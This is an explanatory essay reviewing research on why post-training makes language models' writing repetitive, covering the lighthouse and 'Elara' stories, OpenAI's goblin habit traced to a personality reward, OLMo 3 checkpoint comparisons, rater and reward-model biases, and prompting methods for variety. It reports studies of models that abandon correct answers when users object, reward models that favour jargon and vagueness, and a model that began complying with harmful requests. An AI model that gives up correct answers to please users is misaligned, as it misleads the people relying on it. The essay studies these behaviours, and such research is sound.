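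This could also explain how so few stories might have such a large effect. Suppose one training story in twenty answered an open request such as "Write a story", and these included every story with one of the 11 words. Those words would then appear in 76% of the training stories written for open requests, and OLMo would be copying its examples fairly closely. Hamilton and Mimno may be right to conclude that models do not simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data, but the relevant pattern is the one for open requests. They don't report how often the words appear in those stories, though anyone could count because the data are public.

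The count for preference training is also incomplete because it covers only the preferred answers. DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so if both are about a lighthouse keeper, the pair does little to make lighthouses more likely. A rate of 8.0% among preferred answers would be much stronger evidence that the training promotes lighthouses if the rate among rejected answers were 2% than if it were also 8%. Reinforcement learning is even harder to judge from a dataset because the model learns from answers it writes during training.

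Another model probably wrote many of the lighthouse stories in the preference data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answers for the reasoning version of OLMo came from Qwen3 32B. OLMo may have learned the name Elara from Qwen, but that wouldn't explain where Qwen got it.

All this evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained OLMo without the 3,010 stories to see whether the lighthouse disappeared. Even if it did, those stories might explain only part of the habit. If half of the retrained model's stories took place in a windmill instead, the removed stories would have determined the original setting, but something else would have made the model use one setting so often.

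Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour the safest stories, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they leave this for future work. Their counts give the idea only slight support. The words appear in 22.8% of the stories from a safety dataset, but that is about 23 stories, and the share is nearly as high in the exercises on following instructions. Safety also can't explain the choice of setting, because a story about a bicycle shop would be just as harmless. A direct test would compare the rewards for lighthouse stories with those for equally harmless stories written for the same request.

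### Removing the examples may not remove the habit

Experiments on other habits give mixed results, so deleting every story that mentions Elara from OLMo's training data may not stop the model from writing about her.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post about fine-tuning OLMo models, researchers tried to stop a model from using the stock phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The researchers used several methods to find the documents most responsible for the phrase, removed the top 10% and retrained the model, but it used the phrase as often as before. For most habits they tried, none of the methods did better than removing documents at random.

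The researchers had first tested their methods on a bad habit they planted in the data, and the methods worked there. A method can therefore pass a test with planted examples and still fail on a habit that arose naturally. The researchers also found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the general assistant-like habits. The model had probably learned those habits earlier, in which case almost any kind of fine-tuning might make them visible.

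*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a habit can also come from preference data that contain no clear example of it. Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 35% after preference training with Qwen3 32B's answers as the preferred ones and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%.

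The swap establishes that the preference pairs caused the change, which the lighthouse study could not do for its own habit. But a search of the preference dataset would have found no examples of the model giving in wrongly, and only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help either. The large Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the small one, and apparently this difference affects its answers to unrelated questions in ways that are hard to see. If a habit of writing about lighthouses spreads in the same way, which nobody has shown, deleting the lighthouse stories would achieve little.

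Filtering sometimes works. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that began to comply with certain harmful requests after preference training. Removing the flagged pairs and retraining greatly reduced the problem. Blank and colleagues, who used the same method without success, put the reduction at 63% after 30,000 pairs were removed. So we can't predict from the counts alone whether removing the stories that contain Elara would stop a model from using the name.

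### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

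A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins, which could still be very few. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned them before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, and says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

The goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore far higher with Nerdy than without it:

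$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

That ratio doesn't show whether training caused the habit, because a prompt that asks for playful language might be enough to make the model mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

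OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. A reward with no preference would reach at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets, although OpenAI picked out this reward because it stood out from others, which makes a chance result more likely. The size of the difference matters too, because a tiny bonus in every dataset might have had little effect on training.

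### From one personality to the rest

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblins appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It suggests a feedback loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular word, such as "goblin".
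3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

The fourth step allows a habit to pass from one model to its successor. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as expected from the loop. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase came from the reused answers.

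An outside experiment supports part of this account. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. The table shows how often the word appeared after different kinds of training, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
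| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt created a strong habit that hardly spread to other prompts. But when the model already mentioned goblins without a system prompt, the same training raised the rate with other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which reused answers bring the habit into general training and later training strengthens it. ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins for several months by the time of GPT-5.4, so that model's Nerdy training may have resembled the last row of the table more than the second.

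The training prompt also affected how far a habit spread. After training with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was closer to its default state.

The experiment was much cruder than OpenAI's training, since every example contained a goblin and the method was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In another test, described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers planted goblins in some of the preference data used to train a model, which then mentioned them in about half of its responses, including on unrelated subjects. Using Goodfire's software, they then identified the cause and reduced the mentions. Goodfire sells that software and knew what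 to look for, but the experiment does show that preference data can produce the habit.

### The fix and its delay

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the cause in training, because mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model if all Nerdy users had moved to the other settings.

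OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

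OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained after these changes, so it doesn't show whether they worked. OpenAI also changed the reward and the data together, so even if later models mentioned goblins less often, that wouldn't show whether either change alone would have been enough. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train one model with only the reward removed and another with only the examples removed. That would be a lot of work for such a minor habit, but it might be worthwhile for a more harmful one.

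### What outsiders can check

The lighthouse study is the easier one to verify. Anyone can send the same requests to the same models while they remain available, and search OLMo's training data for Elara. Hamilton and Mimno also released a list of the documents. They can't show that the same data affected the other three models. They write in the abstract that all current models have probably used the preference data containing these words, but they offer no direct evidence for this, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have to open their data to settle it. The differences in names also count against a single shared source, although they don't rule one out.

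OpenAI's explanation is more convincing about the cause, because the company could compare reward scores for the same task and follow the habit through training, while Hamilton and Mimno had no access to such scores. But nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's own description. Outsiders can't see the ChatGPT traffic, the reward scores, the answers from training or the fine-tuning data, and the post doesn't give enough detail to recalculate its main figures. The instruction against goblins was public, however. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in a Codex file on GitHub. The file confirms that OpenAI had a problem with goblins, but not what caused it. The company had little to gain from inventing a mistake in its own training, so its general account is probably true, though the omitted numbers could change how much of the habit can be attributed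 to the Nerdy reward.

People without access to a company's rewards can run a weaker version of the fourth step. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that Meta's Llama used much more after training on human feedback than before it. In an experiment, human evaluators preferred texts with many of these words to texts with few. This makes it plausible that Llama learned to overuse some of these words from human ratings. However, Meta had used ratings from other people, and the experiment can't show that they shared this preference.

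## Finding the training stage that narrows a model's output

The lighthouse and goblin investigations each concerned a single habit, but post-training can also make a model's answers more alike in general. To find out when this happens, researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves after each stage of training. They send every checkpoint the same requests with the same sampling settings, then measure how much each checkpoint's answers differ from one another and how good they are.

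Most companies release only the finished model. OLMo 3's developers also publish the checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can make the comparison.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. All of them descend from the same base model, by three routes:

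- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their training started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including three GPT models. The two later stages followed as before.
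- **RL-Zero** models skipped fine-tuning and preference training. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and removed any written-out reasoning before comparing the answers. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

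| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in fine-tuning, while Instruct also lost a good part of its variety in preference training. The figure of −38 for Instruct is a net loss. Instruct started from a checkpoint that had only 38% of the base model's variety, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised that to 62%.

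The losses also vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. In the full results for stories, the loss from fine-tuning was 56% for Think and 49% for Instruct, and preference training removed only another 6% and 9%. Preference training narrowed news summaries much more, cutting the average distance between Instruct's answers from 0.223 to 0.075. A developer who cares about fiction should therefore look at the fine-tuning examples first, even for a model like Instruct.

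To test whether written-out reasoning narrows the answers by itself, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered straight away. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers' conclusion that variety did not recover is right for most tasks, but in their results it roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the extra variety probably came from bad ones. For stories, variety rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model.

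### Fewer stories, but better ones

The story results show most clearly what post-training gains and loses. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared stories in pairs, it chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

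RL-Zero's 93% therefore doesn't mean that its training is a good way to get varied writing. The training rewarded maths, code, following instructions and general requests, and the judge found RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. RL-Zero also solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%.

The 97% win rate is less impressive than it sounds because the base model, which was not trained to follow requests, is a weak opponent. The judge was also a language model, and it may be biased toward the kind of writing the finished models produce. Most importantly, the judge compared only two stories at a time, so a model that wrote the same excellent lighthouse story 16 times could win every comparison.

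The finished models used more varied wording than the base model but less varied ideas. On the story prompts, a length-adjusted measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. Part of that rise may come from loops in the base model's stories, which would have lowered its score. Still, a tester who counted only phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

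### Examples from too few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output even when it works as intended. It raises the probability of the example answers, word by word, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce their distribution. If the examples come from teacher models that compare time to a river in nine answers out of ten, the fine-tuned model would do the same, even if the base model used many other metaphors.

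The OLMo 3 results support this explanation well. The largest loss of variety came when the examples came from only two teachers, and it was especially large for questions that allow different opinions. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, the finished Think model had lost 78% of the base model's variety. The recovery in Instruct is even better evidence because it shows that the same training method can widen a model's answers when the examples are broader. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning had no built-in tendency towards mode collapse and could leave answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

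The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's examples also left out the reasoning and covered other tasks, such as calling software functions. Nobody trained one model on two teachers and another on ten with everything else equal, so Karouzos and colleagues say only that the losses vary with the data. On two of the 15 tasks, fine-tuned Instruct was less varied than fine-tuned Think. Both routes ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so broader examples may only postpone the loss unless the later stages change too.

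This explanation also leaves open why the teachers' answers were so narrow. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had been through post-training themselves.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to the ratings that developers use for preference training. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they encounter often and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. A rater who reads two equally good jokes may therefore choose the more familiar one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. The bias would narrow a model's answers even if the developers predicted the ratings perfectly and made no mistakes in training. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the new raters would have the same bias.

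To test for the bias, they needed pairs of answers that were equally good but not equally familiar. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and picked 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured familiarity by the average log-probability per token under a base model, because a base model gives high probabilities to common kinds of text.

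The more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, an answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had about a 59% chance of winning. The effect was slightly larger with GLM 4.5. In a further test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the winning answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's ratings, so the tendency is not limited to human raters.

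These results establish a link between familiarity and ratings, but some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for clear or thorough writing. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation, and a base model probably assigns a higher probability to clear, well-organised text. Length could have a similar effect, because raters often prefer longer answers and the average probability per token tends to rise as an answer goes on.

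OLMo 3 also shows that a model's answers can narrow without human raters. Its preference pairs came from a strong and a weak model, or from GPT models' judgments, and Instruct still lost 23% of the base model's variety at this stage. The strong model may have learned to favor familiar text from human ratings in its own training, but the OLMo 3 comparison doesn't test this.

### A small preference for certain words

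Ratings may also explain some overused words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts from their first halves. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, but the lower figure represents only one or two uses, so the exact ratio means little. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did in the original second halves.

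The two versions of Llama differ in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so comparing them can't show which stage is responsible. Juzek and Ward considered fine-tuning an unlikely cause, but the OLMo 3 results show how much it can change a model's output.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested the rating step separately. The post-trained Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version containing many of the suspect words with one of similar length containing few. They left out versions with notorious words such as "delve", which raters might have recognised. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire their raters in poorer countries. Nearly half of the participants failed the attention checks or other requirements. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more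 of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is too small for anyone to notice. A person who rated 20 pairs would choose the wordier version about 10.5 times on average, instead of 10. With 4,039 ratings, the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the ratings cover only 30 pairs of texts, and a few pairs that also differed in some other way could have shifted the result.

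### When the reward model exaggerates

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these predictions match people's preferences. GPT-4o rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people and several models then chose between the plain and altered versions of 100 answers.

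The reward models did not match the majority human judgment 39.4% of the time. Some mismatch is normal, because people also disagree with one another. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models mismatched the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

With lists, however, people mostly agreed with the models, which preferred the list 89.5% of the time. In the four reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model can learn from this that jargon is a sign of a good answer, and then reward it where people would not. Across the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

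These biases probably help make chat replies look alike, with lists and broad, safe claims. It's less clear that they affect plots or metaphors, which Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test.

### What the training objective rewards

A preference of 52.4% hardly seems enough to explain a word that a model uses 29 times as often as before. The missing step may be the training objective. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from ratings, every answer *y* has a reward *R*(*y*), and training looks for the distribution π that maximises

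$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from π₀, its distribution before this stage, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the answer with the highest reward, a problem that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse.

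The best distribution follows in two steps. The probabilities have to add up to one, which a constant λ enforces. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(*y*), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into one constant *Z*, gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

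So the new probability is proportional to the old probability times *e* to the power of the reward divided by β. DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum. For two answers *a* and *b*, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\,(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this ratio. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its responses and to a weaver in the other 40%.

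| Rewards | River | Weaver |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, for any β | 60% | 40% |
| River 0.1 higher, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| River 0.1 higher, β = 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| River 0.1 lower, β = 0.1 | 36% | 64% |
| Equal apart from a typicality bonus (fifth power) | 88% | 12% |

If the metaphors are equally good and get equal rewards, perfect training would keep the weaver at 40%. It would never raise a rare answer to the level of an equally good common one. If the rewards differ, a small β turns a slight advantage into near certainty. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

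The last row combines the objective with typicality bias. Suppose raters add a bonus of α ln π₀(*y*) to the true quality of an answer. This bonus multiplies the old probability, π₀(*y*), by *e*^(bonus/β), which equals π₀(*y*)^(α/β), so the old probability is raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 5. The fifth powers of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.0778 and 0.0102, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 88% and 12%. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect.

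The size of the exponent in practice is unclear. From the HelpSteer ratings, Zhang and colleagues estimate an α of about 0.6, which would give an exponent of 7 at the same β. But they measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, correcting for this would give an exponent of 1.06 at a β of 0.1, which would barely change the 60% and 40%, and an exponent of 7 only at a β of 0.001. Their test is better evidence that the bias exists than that it causes most of the narrowing.

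A typicality bonus also can't change which answer is most likely, because it raises probabilities to a power, which leaves their order the same. Post-training often changed a model's favourite random number, so something else must contribute to that change.

The same arithmetic shows how a slight preference for certain words could grow. Under the standard model of ratings, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. That difference multiplies the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 at a β of 0.1, and by about 15,000 at a β of 0.01.

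### Does training reach the optimum?

In theory, the penalty prevents a complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every possible answer a nonzero probability if the starting model did. In practice, a user will never see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

Real training doesn't always end up near the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2 and gave both numbers the same reward. According to the formula, the two should have kept their original proportions. Instead, in all but one of the runs with the ordinary method, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

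Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output. The model learns from answers that it samples, so a common answer gets more chances to be rewarded than a rare one. In their simplified setting, an answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two correct answers have the same advantage, the score of the more common one rises faster, which makes that answer even more common.

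Suppose a model starts with 6% of its probability on one correct answer, 4% on another and 90% on a wrong one. The split between the correct answers starts at 60 to 40, and the equation puts it at about 92 to 8 by the time only 1% is left on the wrong answer. After that the split changes very slowly, because an answer can't score much above the average when nearly every answer is correct. The calculation leaves out the penalty, which would pull the split back towards 60 to 40. It also treats each answer as separate, whereas in a real network a change to one answer affects others.

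*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why models may lose more variety in practice than the formula predicts. A real network can't represent every distribution, and the ideal one may be among those it can't. In that case, when β is small, a slightly higher share of correct answers outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors a narrow but reliable model.

The OLMo 3 results are a reason not to treat this loss of variety as inevitable. Its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so under the formula it should have lost all its variety. Instead, Think gained a little, Instruct lost 5% and RL-Zero lost 7%. Training stopped long before any optimum, and the rewards had little to do with most of the tasks. The kind of reward made some difference, with RL-Zero keeping 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded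 for working code.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues with a chat model points the same way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, then counted distinct answers to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the method, with an uncertainty of about 0.25. This isn't a clear decline, though the model may already have been through post-training and had less variety to lose. The paper's title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is stronger than its evidence. In the revised abstract, they say that the distribution training aims for depends jointly on the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty, and that it is narrow under common settings.

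### Fitting the explanations together

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) suggest that the training method matters less than how one-sided the training signal is. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism, and trained models towards one side with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. With all three methods, that side came to dominate the models' answers, even on topics left out of the training. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning chose it on nearly all new questions after seeing only a small part of the training data.

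The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when a prompt asked them to. More training increased this effect, as did a weaker penalty in DPO and RLHF. Narrowing can therefore limit what a prompt can recover as well as a model's default answers. The experiment was extreme because every example favoured the same side, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many goals.

The three explanations are compatible, and they mostly apply at different points. In OLMo 3, the fine-tuning examples account for the largest measured loss of variety. In preference training and reinforcement learning, raters or a reward model can score some answers slightly higher, and the objective determines how far that advantage grows. The evidence is strongest for the fine-tuning examples, because variety came back when the examples changed. The evidence on raters is mostly correlational. The mathematics of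 the objective is sound, but it describes an end point that a training run may never get near.

### Is it only the removal of bad answers?

Post-training is meant to remove some answers. On the school maths problems, the OLMo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Many of the base model's different answers were mistakes, so losing them is an improvement. Some researchers have argued that most of the lost variety is of this kind.

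Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. For example, if post-training cut the average distance between all answers from 0.20 to 0.08 and the distance between correct answers from 0.15 to 0.07, the drops would be 0.12 and 0.08. Two thirds of the narrowing would then remain among the correct answers, and the removal of wrong answers would explain the other third.

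| Task | Share of the narrowing that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The reply is therefore largely right about code but mostly wrong about instructions, where a request for a text without commas, for example, still allows a wide range of content. The figure for HumanEval may be too low because it comes from general text embeddings. Measures designed for code showed that Think's correct programs were quite similar in structure.

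Less variety can be a loss even among correct answers. A common way to improve accuracy is to draw many answers and keep the most frequent one. With 16 answers per problem, this voting raised the base model's score on the school maths problems by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had much less room to improve, but voting also helped it less because its answers were nearly identical. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more answers mostly repeats the error, and voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

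Removing bad answers can't explain narrowing when all the options are equally good. For example, no digit is a better random digit than another, but post-training moved most of one OLMo 3 model's probability to "3".

Stories fall somewhere between digits and maths. The judge preferred the finished models' stories 97% of the time, so some of the base model's 6.9 effective stories were probably not worth reading. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models keep more variety than others when only high-quality answers count. That finding doesn't show how many good, distinct stories OLMo 3 lost.

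To find out, a tester would have to collect stories of similar quality from each checkpoint and compare how varied each set is. This would take a lot of sampling. If the base model wins at most 3% of its comparisons, getting ten winning stories for one prompt means generating more than 300.

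## Getting more varied writing through prompts and selection

People who use a model through a chat window or an API (a connection that lets their own programs send requests) can't undo its post-training, but they can change the request, choose among several answers and edit the result. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

### Adding specific material

The easiest way to get more variety is to add a detail to the request that the model would not have picked, such as a real street or an unusual job. "Write a story" leaves every choice to the model, and about half of the stories written that way included a lighthouse.

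Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 15 models write stories with and without five pictograms to incorporate. This small addition to the prompt modestly reduced the average embedding similarity between stories, from 0.312 to 0.271. Showing the pictograms as an image instead of listing them as words made character names more varied in four of five model families.

The ideas for a story should come from outside the model. *GENIE* (2026) scores how much a story differs from other models' stories for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of six features. When five open models wrote a detailed outline before the story, the scores rose by 0.03 for perspective and 0.02 for style, but not at all for plot or setting. Outlining presumably helped so little because the models planned the same kinds of stories they usually write.

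Sample sentences in a prompt can also make the output more repetitive. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion whose prompt for diary-like entries offered two possible openings. Of the companion's 184 entries, 99.5% began with one of the two.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Asking for five ideas in one reply usually gives a wider range than asking five times in fresh conversations, because the model can avoid what it has already written. Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their work on raters' preference for familiar text, adds probabilities to the list:

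1. The prompt asks for five answers, each with a probability.
2. The model writes the answers and puts a number next to each one.
3. The user, or a program, draws one answer in proportion to those numbers.
4. For more unusual results, the prompt can ask only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10.

In their writing tests, Zhang and colleagues kept all the answers to measure how much they varied. When they simulated conversations, they drew just one, because each turn needs a single reply.

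Their explanation is that a request for one joke returns the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution returns the most typical *distribution*, which can be broad. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large body of training text. This supports the explanation for well-known lists, but short stories have no such frequencies to compare against.

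The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, so they may not match its next-token distribution or even add up to one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work on question answering in which the stated confidences often added up to more than one. Dividing each number by the total makes them add up to one but doesn't correct any bias in them.

By embedding distance, Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

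| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities produced the improvement. The paper's headline improvement in human ratings, 25.7%, matches only the result for poems. The same calculation gives 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

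Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the variety that training had removed. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference training, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling.

The main drawback is the extra text the model has to generate. Someone who keeps one answer in five pays for all five and waits longer. Quality also fell when the model had to give too many answers to a single prompt. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones and lost less quality.

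### Later tests of Verbalized Sampling

Tests by other researchers support asking for several answers at once but are less clear about whether asking for probabilities helps. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution over travel destinations produced 34 or 35 places, while 300 separate requests for a single destination produced only two. The comparison didn't include a request for a list without probabilities.

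*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared asking for a plain list with asking for a list and probabilities, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain list and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 93.8%. The original wording of Verbalized Sampling did worse than the plain list on both models, at 77.6% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for Llama 8B. For short factual answers, a plain list therefore did about as well or better.

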